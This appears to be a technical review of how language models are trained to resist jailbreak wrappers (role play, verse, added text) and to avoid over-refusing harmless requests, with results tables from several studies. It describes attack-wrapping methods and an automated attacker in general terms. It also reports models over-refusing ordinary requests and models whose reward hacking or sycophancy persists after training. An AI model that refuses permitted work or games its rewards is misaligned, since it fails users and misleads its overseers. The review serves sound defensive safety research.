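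Researchers still train on WildJailbreak. In *ReSI* (October 2026), all the methods for generating attacks start from WildJailbreak's training prompts, and later rounds of training add newly generated attacks. ReSI is a research recipe, so it doesn't show whether any model maker still uses the dataset for a released model.

### Training a model to match its own response to the plain request

WildJailbreak's refusals came from GPT-3.5, an older model with its own tendencies and policies. If the model being trained already refuses the plain request, its own refusal can be used instead. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this on four open Gemma models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

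They took harmful requests from HarmBench and wrapped each one in several ways, including role play, added text before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests. They kept a pair only if the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, so that each pair had a failure to fix and a refusal to copy. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily the starting model refused.

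The output-based method is ordinary supervised training. The model answers the plain request once, and the developer trains it for one pass to give that answer to the jailbreak-wrapped version.

The activation-based method matches the model's internal states instead. Let $h_{t,l}$ be the model's state at token $t$ and layer $l$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{wrapped}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{plain}) \rVert^2\right]$$

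where $h^{0}$ comes from a frozen copy of the starting model and the average runs over all layers and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Training on every token made the process unstable. If the wrapper adds text after the request, the shared ending may be no more than an end-of-prompt marker, which leaves the method little to match.

For comparison, the researchers also trained on "stale" responses from the previous generation of models (Gemma 2 for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 for Gemini 2.5). A fourth method, DPO, trained the model to prefer its answer to the plain request over its answer to the wrapped one. Each cell below gives the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests in wrappers, followed by the share of harmless wrapped requests that the model answered.

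| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% / 98.1% | 76.4% / 97.1% | 67.8% / 98.1% |
| Own responses | 33.7% / 92.4% | 11.0% / 89.4% | 2.9% / 73.1% |
| Stale responses | 3.9% / 81.9% | 6.1% / 69.9% | 11.2% / 87.5% |
| DPO | 20.8% / 91.4% | 5.6% / 76.2% | 3.5% / 63.8% |
| Activations | 72.4% / 100.0% | 56.3% / 100.0% | 52.2% / 95.2% |

Output-based training protected Gemini very well, but the trained model refused about a quarter of the harmless wrapped requests. This fits the WildJailbreak results, since the training data here also contained no harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues left them out to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would solve the problem. The over-refusal estimates are imprecise because the harmless wrapped set has only 105 prompts. Gemini answered 73.1% of them, with an interval from about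 64% to 82%.

The activation-based method rarely increased refusals of harmless wrapped requests, but more than half of the ClearHarm attacks still succeeded on these three models. It did much better on the older Gemma 2 27B, where it cut attack success from 71.3% to 13.5%. Combining the two methods on Gemini worked no better than the output-based method alone.

Fresh responses had no clear advantage over stale ones. On all three models, whichever version blocked more attacks also refused more harmless wrapped requests, so the two kinds of response may have put the models at different points on the same trade-off. The researchers picked one learning rate for each method and model by its balance of safety and helpfulness on other prompts, and a different rate could have moved the results along that trade-off. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with stale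 responses than with fresh ones.

Irpan and colleagues say they tested on a mix of seen and unseen jailbreaks. They don't report results for the two separately, so the low attack success rates could come largely from the seen ones.

### A weaker result on other models

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried the output-based method on five open models and found no average benefit against jailbreaks. Attack success on ClearHarm went from 35% to 36%, and on two other test sets it stayed the same or rose by about two points. Results varied by model. Attack success fell from 35% to 27% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 51% to 61% for Gemma 3 4B, although each figure comes from only 100 prompts.

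The difference may come from the training data. Gautam and colleagues began with 400 plain WildJailbreak requests, and the same kind of filtering left 65 to 175 per model. They also trained small add-on weights (LoRA), whereas Irpan and colleagues updated the attention layers directly. One of their five models answered only 6% of the ClearHarm attacks before training, so it had little room to improve.

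A new variant worked better. It matches a model's attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others), and it lowered average attack success on ClearHarm to 27%. But it raised the rate for the safest of the five models from 6% to 27%, so developers would need to test it on their own models before relying on it.

### Correcting the responses a model actually gives

Output-based consistency training trains a model on a refusal it wrote before training began. If the model later starts its response to a wrapped request with "What a great scene", the training has not shown it how to recover, because the recorded refusal contains no such opening.

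Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this by training on responses that the model writes as it learns. At each step, the model responds to the wrapped request $\tilde{x}$, and a frozen copy of the starting model, which sees only the plain request $x$, rates each token $y_t$ of that response. The difference between their log-probabilities is

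$$\delta_t = \log P_{\theta}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log P_{0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model in training and $P_0$ is the frozen copy. Training pushes this difference down. If the model opens with "Sure" at a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives that word 0.01, the difference is $\log 60$, about 4.1, and the model learns to avoid the word. If it opens with "I'm" at 0.3 and the frozen copy gives 0.9, the difference is about −1.1, and the word becomes more likely. Nobody has to record a refusal, because the frozen copy's probabilities serve as the target.

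The jailbreak experiment used 100 HarmBench requests for training and 100 others for testing, each with one wrapped version. Most of the wrappers came from data that Peng and colleagues had released, and the researchers generated replacements for some that no longer worked. All the wrappers in both sets were role plays or fictional scenarios from the PAIR family, so a good score shows that the model refuses new requests in a familiar kind of wrapper.

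On that test, attack success fell from 32–38% to at most 1.1% with on-policy training and at most 4.1% with recorded refusals. The intervals for the two methods overlap.

The researchers then trained another language model to attack each defended model, using reinforcement learning on 15 of the test requests. Each attacker then had 40 attempts at each of 83 other test requests.

| Model | No defence | Recorded refusals | On-policy |
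|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed table. For recorded refusals, the table gives an average attack success of 9.6%, but the abstract gives 13% and the main text 5%. On-policy training does better in all three. The attacker could invent its own framing, but it started from examples of the same role-play family, so even this demanding test isn't a clean test of a new kind of wrapper.

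The perfect score for gpt-oss-20b trained on recorded refusals means little, because the training ruined the model and the judge counts a response with no relevant content as a refusal. The model's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 3.5% on difficult science questions and from 90.6% to 6.8% on mathematics. With on-policy training, its accuracy was 57.6% on the science questions and 88.4% on mathematics.

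Capability loss was small in some models but not in others, despite the phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. On-policy training cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.1% to 37.9% on the science questions and from 80.8% to 59.2% on mathematics. Qwen3-4B kept its scores on both but fell from 84.3% to 68.4% on a test of following precise instructions.

Some of on-policy training's advantage over recorded refusals may also come from the training settings. The learning rate for recorded refusals was ten times higher, which could explain much of the damage to gpt-oss-20b. On-policy training also used far more data. For Qwen3-4B, it made 18 passes over the 100 requests with eight new responses per request each time, or 14,400 responses in total. The recorded set had only one response per request, and the model trained on each one five times. A fairer baseline would use the same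 learning rate and several recorded refusals per request. If on-policy training still did better, its advantage would more likely come from correcting the model's own mistakes.

### Fixed refusals and the model's own

After collecting wrapped requests, a developer has to choose what the model should learn to say in response. The simplest target is a fixed refusal, either one stock sentence for every request or a set of refusals from another model. She can use one for any request she considers harmful, however her model currently responds, but the quality of the refusals depends on their source. WildTeaming reports that training on older public safety datasets raised attack success on plain HarmBench requests to 66.0%, from 59.1% with no safety data. It suggests that this may be because many of the "preferred" responses in those datasets were only better than the alternative, and not good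 refusals.

Fixed targets also go out of date. If a developer decides her model should discuss a topic it used to refuse, the old targets will still train it to refuse. Training on responses from a much weaker model can also damage a model's ability. In Irpan and colleagues' experiments on reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion, targets from GPT-3.5 Turbo cut Gemini's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, while Gemini's own responses lowered it by about one point.

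The model's own refusals follow its current policy and style, and nobody has to write them. But as with self-distillation from English, this method can only extend what the model already does. If the model answers a harmful request without jailbreak framing, consistency training would teach it to give the same harmful answer in every wrapper, which is why Irpan and colleagues filtered their data. Checking only one response per request is a weak filter, because a request that the model refuses half the time will get through half the time. It would be safer to sample several responses and keep only the requests that the model refuses every time.

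Consistency training can also entrench bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. This usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Sycophancy usually got worse, and it fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani didn't test jailbreaks, but Gautam and colleagues found a related problem when they trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm after a user had repeatedly rejected its answers. The attack success rate on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%, perhaps because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure.

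A model that would normally comply with a harmful request can still produce a refusal in its own words if it is instructed to refuse. To build response pairs for the multilingual experiments, Neuwinger and colleagues sampled three ordinary answers to each harmful prompt, then one more under a system instruction that forced a refusal. Training on that refusal with the instruction removed can then teach the model to refuse without it. Han and colleagues did something similar for safety advice by giving the frozen copy of the model a relevant fact that the model in training didn't see. Self-generated targets therefore require some prompt that produces the right behaviour, but it needn't be the plain request.

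One convenience of consistency training is that the model's own behaviour determines which requests get refusals. Forced refusals lose this, so if a developer forces them for a whole dataset, any harmless request mislabelled as harmful gets one too. She could use the model's ordinary refusals where they are reliable and check by hand the requests that need a forced one. None of these studies compares stock, borrowed and self-generated refusals on the same wrapped requests, so the choice still depends mostly on how often the starting model refuses the plain versions.

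## Keeping the model from refusing harmless requests

Safety examples that lower attack success often make models refuse more harmless requests too. When refusals of harmful past-tense requests made up 5% of its fine-tuning data, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from refusing 3% of harmless prompts to refusing 22%. Olmo and LLaMA also became overcautious after safety training. Augmentation adds another risk because developers usually rewrite only the harmful requests.

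### A form that appears only with refusals

Suppose a developer has 500 harmful questions with refusals and 5,000 harmless questions with helpful answers. Her model answers harmful requests when they are written in verse, so she rewrites the 500 harmful questions as verse and adds the new versions to the set.

| Form | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 500 refusals | 5,000 helpful answers |
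| Verse | 500 refusals | none |

In this data, the response is a refusal for 9% of questions and for every prompt written in verse. A model that refuses all verse fits the training set as well as one that works out what each poem asks for, so training does not favour the second model.

Adding 500 harmless poems with helpful answers fills the empty cell, so half of the poems now get a refusal. The best a model could do from form alone is to give refusing and answering equal probability, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, on every poem. A model can bring this loss close to zero by using the content, so training now favours doing so.

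If the harmless poems in the training data are all about daffodils, the model could still learn to refuse any verse that mentions a burglar. A poem about a burglar who loses his nerve is a better benign counterpart because it shares both the form and the vocabulary of the harmful request. WildJailbreak includes similar counterparts for jailbreak wrappers, which nearly eliminated refusals of harmless wrapped requests. Every form that a developer adds, whether a tense, a language or a task format, needs its own harmless examples.

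### Harmless phrases inside harmful requests

Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. In one example, a user wants help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training pair links a refusal to the whole request, including "create a video" and "can you help me". They call what remains of a request without its harmful intent a "refusal trigger".

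GPT-4o extracted the triggers by listing the harmless events in each harmful request and writing a version that kept those events but dropped the harm. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. If GPT-4o refused to answer the new version, the extraction was repeated. GPT-4o also rephrased each trigger at three levels. The first kept all the content, the second could drop one detail, and the third could drop anything.

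The researchers then fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 model on refusals and general examples, giving the refusals a weight of 0.2 in the loss. Before training, the model refused 4% of the triggers. Afterwards it refused 71% of both the triggers and their reworded versions, 64% of the versions that could lack one detail and 45% of the loosest ones. In a similar experiment on Llama 2, the model's internal states were closer to those for the triggers on ordinary prompts it refused than on ones it answered. This fits the explanation, but the triggers also resemble the harmful requests they came from, so closeness to those requests could produce the same pattern.

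Triggers are probably not the whole cause either. When the researchers used about 22,000 Alpaca examples as the benign data, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, even though these have almost nothing in common with a request about a filing cabinet.

### Repetitive refusals

The responses may be another cause. The training loss counts only response tokens, so Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how varied the responses are in three safety datasets and a sample of general instruction data in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*. The table gives token entropy, assumed to be in bits, and the share of two-token sequences that are distinct.

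| Data | Entropy, responses | Entropy, requests and responses | Distinct pairs, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 9.41 | 4.8% |
| Tülu 3, safety part | 10.05 | 11.22 | 10.3% |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 12.30 | 15.2% |
| Tülu 3, general part | 12.05 | 12.18 | 20.5% |

A text with an entropy of 9.18 bits is about as varied as one that draws evenly on 580 tokens. An entropy of 12.05 bits corresponds to about 4,200 tokens.

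The paper's abstract uses the WildJailbreak figure for safety data in general, although the other two safety sets are more varied. The general sample also includes Spanish text, with "sin embargo" among its most common phrases, and text in several languages uses more tokens. The gap between 9.18 and 12.05 therefore probably overstates the effect of repetitive refusals. Still, responses in all three safety sets are less varied than the general ones.

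Measuring the entropy of requests and responses together can hide repetitive responses. Including the requests removes the entropy gap between WildGuardMix and the general data and roughly halves the gap for the safety part of Tülu 3, but barely changes WildJailbreak's. Augmentation can also hide repetition. If a developer writes each harmful request in ten forms and attaches the same refusal to all of them, the requests become more varied, but the data contains ten times as many copies of each refusal.

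Liu and colleagues doubt that better data can solve this, because a refusal has to be direct, unambiguous and legally defensible, which leaves few ways to write one, however varied the requests are. Their argument is about how refusals are worded, so it is no reason to doubt that training on varied requests teaches a model to refuse new forms of harmful request.

Their evidence that repetition causes over-refusal is weak. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on sets of 100,000 examples with different shares of safety data, and report that false refusals rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the set. It would be strange for a model fine-tuned on no safety data to refuse 63% of harmless prompts. The paper defines the measure as "the precision of rejecting benign prompts", which may not be a refusal rate.

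### Over-refusal without refusal examples

If stock refusals were the only cause, a model trained without them shouldn't over-refuse. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, trained four base models in this way. They collected 1,000 harmful answers to toxic prompts and mixed them with ordinary Alpaca examples. On the ordinary examples, the model learned to imitate the answer as usual. On the harmful ones, training pushed it away from the answer. For each token $y_t$ of a harmful answer, the loss was

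$$-\Bigl\lVert e(y_t) - \sum_{w} Q_\theta(w)\, e(w) \Bigr\rVert^2$$

where $e(w)$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of token $w$ and $Q_\theta(w)$ is the probability that the model gives to $w$ as the next token. The sum is the average meaning of the model's prediction. Training moves this average away from the harmful token, so words with similar meanings also become less likely.

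The method needed few examples. After training with 100 harmful answers, Llama 7B responded harmfully to 5 of 518 test prompts, while a version trained on 100 safe responses of the kind Bianchi and colleagues used responded harmfully to 80.

Over-refusal still increased as the models became safer. On a plot of over-refusal against safety, the models trained to avoid harmful answers lay on roughly the same curve as those trained on safe responses. Lu and colleagues conclude that refusal examples are not the reason for over-refusal.

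A safer conclusion is that over-refusal can arise without them. The toxic prompts were paired only with answers the model should avoid, so the model may have learned to treat a word like "kill" as a reason not to help. This is the same gap in the data as before, but in vocabulary rather than form, and it fits the evidence on refusal triggers. The experiment also included only one kind of safe response, so other kinds might give a better trade-off.

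### Benign data matched to the triggers

Xue and colleagues address this by training the model to answer the triggers. They extracted 248 triggers from their harmful training requests and used them as the benign data instead of about 22,000 Alpaca examples. The table shows the results for the uncensored Llama 3 model. Koala is a collection of ordinary user prompts, and OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless prompts that even strong models tend to refuse.

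| Benign data | Koala refused | School maths refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | Attack success, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5.0% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Alpaca, about 22,000 | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Triggers, 248 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Triggers, one detail may be missing | 54.6% | – | – | 3.5% |
| Triggers, any details may be missing | 60.3% | – | – | 4.2% |

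In the paper's own results, refusals stayed well above their starting level on most of these tests, contrary to the claim in its text that the method brings them below that level. Even so, the triggers did far better than Alpaca, using about a ninetieth as many examples.

Part of that lead may come from a poor baseline. Bianchi and colleagues also used Alpaca, and their model still answered ordinary instructions. A model that refuses nearly every maths problem after similar training may have been trained on refusals for too many steps, or with too much weight on them.

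The last two rows make a fairer comparison because their sets are presumably about the same size, with one rewrite of each trigger at each level. Dropping a single detail raised refusals of Koala prompts from 21.1% to 54.6%, nearly as high as with Alpaca, so close resemblance to the harmful requests seems to matter a great deal. However, it also reduced safety somewhat, since SORRY-Bench attacks succeeded about twice as often with the closest counterparts as with the looser ones.

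Adding benign counterparts worked less well for Lu and colleagues. They took the toxic words from their 1,000 harmful prompts, generated five harmless prompts for each word, and added all 3,335 to the training data with answers from Mixtral, a model that seldom refuses. Llama 7B ended up less safe than when it was trained without them. When the researchers increased the penalty on harmful answers, the model began to reply in languages other than English.

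They suspect that AI-generated data damaged the model. But language models also wrote the benign prompts in the other two studies, which had better results. In this study, the counterparts outnumbered the harmful prompts by more than three to one, which may have diluted the safety training. The loss also taught the model only what to move away from, so an irrelevant reply in another language would satisfy it as well as a refusal would. This failure may therefore be weak evidence about how counterparts work in ordinary refusal training.

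### Taking the stock sentence out of refusals

Kim and Kim changed the responses and kept the requests the same. They separated each of their 256 refusals into a stock refusal sentence and the reasons that followed it, then fine-tuned four base models on different versions of these refusals. Each cell gives the share of harmless but risky-sounding prompts the model answered, followed by the share of harmful AdvBench requests it answered.

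| Training response | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence only | 46% / 3% | 55% / 5% | 54% / 1% | 42% / 1% |
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 40% / 2% | 52% / 1% | 48% / 1% | 47% / 2% |
| One of 15 phrasings, then reasons | 55% / 2% | 63% / 10% | 48% / 6% | 55% / 4% |
| Reasons only | 65% / 2% | 76% / 4% | 68% / 0% | 71% / 3% |
| Reasons that name the request | 75% / 4% | 84% / 6% | 73% / 2% | 76% / 3% |

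Removing the stock sentence raised the share of harmless prompts answered by 20 to 25 percentage points in all four models. Reasons that named the request, such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behaviour is illegal", helped further. When the researchers cut each explanation to its first sentence, about the length of a stock refusal, Llama answered 69% of the harmless prompts, so length doesn't explain the difference.

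Varying the phrasing of refusals is the easiest of these changes, but the least reliable. With 15 refusal phrasings, the share of harmless prompts answered rose by 15 percentage points for Llama and 11 for Mistral, but did not improve for Gemma. Mistral also answered more of the harmful AdvBench requests, up from 1% to 10%.

A fixed opening can make a model answer fewer harmless prompts even if the opening has nothing to do with refusing. Starting every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" reduced the share of harmless prompts answered from 65% to 45% for Llama and from 76% to 52% for Mistral, though Qwen lost only 6 points. This is better evidence that repetitive responses contribute to over-refusal than the entropy figures are.

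Leaving out the stock sentence seems to make the model only slightly less safe. On another set of harmful requests, Llama answered 6% after training on reasons alone and 2% with the stock sentence included. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the figures were 2% and 0%. Both versions resisted jailbreaks about equally well. Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama answered 83% of harmless prompts, still more than any of the Llama versions here, so small training sets like these are no substitute for a full training process.

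The researchers also increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048. If the number of general examples stayed at 1,024, the safety examples' share of the data rose from 20% to 67%, and the number of updates more than doubled. The table shows the share of harmless prompts answered.

| Safety examples | Llama, stock sentence only | Llama, reasons only | Qwen, stock sentence only | Qwen, reasons only |
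|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46% | 65% | 42% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 71% | 37% | 70% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 67% | 25% | 58% |
| 2,048 | 18% | 66% | 19% | 56% |

Llama ended up refusing four in five harmless prompts when trained on stock refusals. When the refusals contained only explanations, it refused no more harmless prompts at 2,048 examples than at 256, although Qwen did refuse more. The safe proportion of refusals in the training data therefore depends on what they contain, and a limit found with stock refusals may be too strict for explanations.

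### Reflection before a refusal

When Kim and Kim moved the stock refusal sentence to the end of the response, after the reasons, the share of harmless prompts answered rose by 7 to 16 percentage points in their four models. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar order in its training method. Each safety example begins with a short reflection on the request and ends with a standard refusal.

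One study fine-tuned 15 base models, with between 2 and 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 general examples and 200 that each contained a request, a reflection on it and a refusal. In one version, the base model wrote the reflections itself after seeing a few samples, and in another GPT-4 wrote them. The comparison models were trained on the same requests and refusals without reflections. With GPT-4's reflections, Llama-2-70B answered 96% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 64%, and refused harmful requests as reliably as before. General ability hardly changed.

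Training on GPT-4's reflections reduced over-refusal more than training on the models' own, and sometimes produced safer models too. Gemma-2-9B answered 10% of one set of harmful requests after training on its own reflections, 7% after training without reflections, and 3% after training on GPT-4's. A base model can write a poor argument about whether a request is harmful, and training then teaches it to repeat that kind of argument.

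Asking models to reflect through prompting alone gave mixed results. When Si and colleagues prompted released chat models to think about each request first, Gemma 7B's compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 52% to 68%. Kim and Kim found no consistent benefit from adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts for their fine-tuned models, though the two studies used different prompts and models. For developers who control the training data, including reflections in the examples looks like the safer choice.

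### Training near the boundary

Contrastive refinement tries to separate harmful requests from harmless look-alikes inside the model. Take two harmless requests, $a$ ("How do I kill a Python process?") and $b$ ("Where can I shoot a good photo?"), and a harmful one, $c$ ("How do I kill my neighbour?"). If $h$ is the model's internal state, a common kind of contrastive loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m + \lVert h(a)-h(b)\rVert - \lVert h(a)-h(c)\rVert\bigr)$$

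where $m$ is a margin. If $a$ is at a distance of 4 from $b$ and 3 from $c$, and the margin is 1, the loss is 2. Training reduces it by moving the harmless requests together and the harmful one away. But separating these states doesn't teach the model what to say, so it still needs refusals and helpful answers. The separation may also hold only for the kinds of pair in the training data, so the developer should test it on held-out forms.

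Boundary-aware self-distillation uses harmless requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. A developer could sample ten responses to each borderline harmless request. If the model refuses four times and answers six times, she can train it on one of its answers. This leaves out requests that the model already answers every time, but she needs another source of answers to requests that it always refuses. She also has to be sure that each request is harmless, because the method would reinforce a harmful answer just as effectively.

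Liu and colleagues change the training loss and leave the data alone. They add a term that depends on how the model's internal states vary:

$$-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the variation along the $j$-th principal direction, so the fraction is the share of variation along the top $k$ of $d$ directions. Because of the minus sign, training increases this share. The abstract describes the opposite, a penalty on excessive concentration, so it would be worth checking the code before reproducing the method. With the extra term, the reported XSTest score rose from 51% to 86% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 56% to 89% for one with 8 billion, and the models also resisted more harmful requests. The explanation for these gains remains uncertain until someone settles which way the term is meant to work.

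### From borderline prompts to ordinary traffic

Suppose a service receives 500 harmless but borderline requests in a day. A model with an over-refusal rate of 3% refuses 15 of them, and one with a rate of 22% refuses 110. The 95 extra refusals matter to the people who sent those requests, but the 22% rate applies only to harmless borderline requests, not to all the requests the service receives.

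If borderline requests make up a share $s$ of harmless traffic, the overall refusal rate is

$$s\,r_{\text{borderline}} + (1-s)\,r_{\text{ordinary}}$$

If the service handles 100,000 harmless requests a day, $s$ is 0.5%. If both models refuse 0.1% of the ordinary ones, or about 100 a day, their totals are 115 and 210 refusals, or roughly 0.1% and 0.2% of harmless traffic.

Suppose the model with the 3% rate also refuses 1% of ordinary requests. It then refuses 995 ordinary requests and 15 borderline ones. That total of 1,010 is nearly five times as many as the other model refuses, even though the other model has the worse borderline score. A developer who tests only on XSTest or OR-Bench would choose the model that refuses more requests overall.

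A model's refusal rate can differ widely between benchmarks. Xue and colleagues also trained the uncensored Llama by reinforcement learning, with a rule-based reward for safe behaviour and the triggers as benign data. The model refused 4.4% of Koala prompts and 57.1% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. One rate can't be inferred from the other, partly because the OR-Bench-Hard prompts were selected to be difficult for models.

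An average over all traffic can also hide a serious problem for some users. Half the requests from a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who writes about poisoners may be borderline. At the 22% rate, the model would refuse about 11% of all their requests. A developer therefore needs a test set of borderline requests, a sample of ordinary requests and, if possible, a sample from the users most likely to ask about sensitive subjects.

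### What to adjust first

Developers should add benign counterparts before making other adjustments. If a form or phrase appears only with refusals, the data favours refusing whenever it appears, and the other adjustments can at best weaken that tendency. They should check that every added form has harmless examples, and that some of these share the subject matter and vocabulary of the harmful requests.

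Training on refusals that give reasons referring to the specific request, or that follow a short reflection, reduced over-refusal in several models without removing any safety examples. Adding more refusal phrasings reduces it less reliably.

Lowering the proportion of refusal examples in the training data is a less precise way to reduce over-refusal, because it can also make the model less safe. In the past-tense experiment, the mixture with the lowest over-refusal also allowed the most attacks to succeed. It makes sense to lower the proportion only after the counterparts and responses are in place, since both change how many refusal examples the model can be trained on before it refuses too much.

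Preference optimisation is best done last because it can target the mistakes that remain. For a harmless request, the developer pairs a helpful answer with a refusal the model gave, and trains the model to prefer the answer. For a harmful request, she does the reverse. She needs both kinds of pair. In the MSafeTemp experiments, DPO reduced over-refusal, but in Guan and colleagues' experiment, pairs chosen for their safety contrast made a small model refuse harmless prompts even more often. If she then changed the earlier fine-tuning data, she would have to collect new pairs, because the model would make different mistakes.

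After each adjustment, she should rerun the same development tests for harmful and harmless requests. The pattern of failures gives some idea of where to look for the problem.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers a harmless question but refuses it in verse | Verse appears mostly with refusals | Add harmless verse, some of it on sensitive subjects |
| It refuses "kill a Python process" in every form | Alarming words appear mostly with refusals | Add counterparts that share those words |
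| It over-refuses in one language only | That language has too few helpful examples | Add harmless requests in that language |
| Its refusals are nearly identical and don't mention the request | The training responses are repetitive | Use reasons that name the request, or reflections |
| It refuses recipes and maths problems | Refusals have too much weight, or training went on too long | Lower the mixing proportion or the number of updates |
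| It sometimes answers and sometimes refuses the same harmless request | Training left its preference unsettled | Use preference pairs made from its own responses |
| Attack success rises after she adds counterparts | Some counterparts are harmful, or they outnumber the refusals | Check the labels, then restore the balance |
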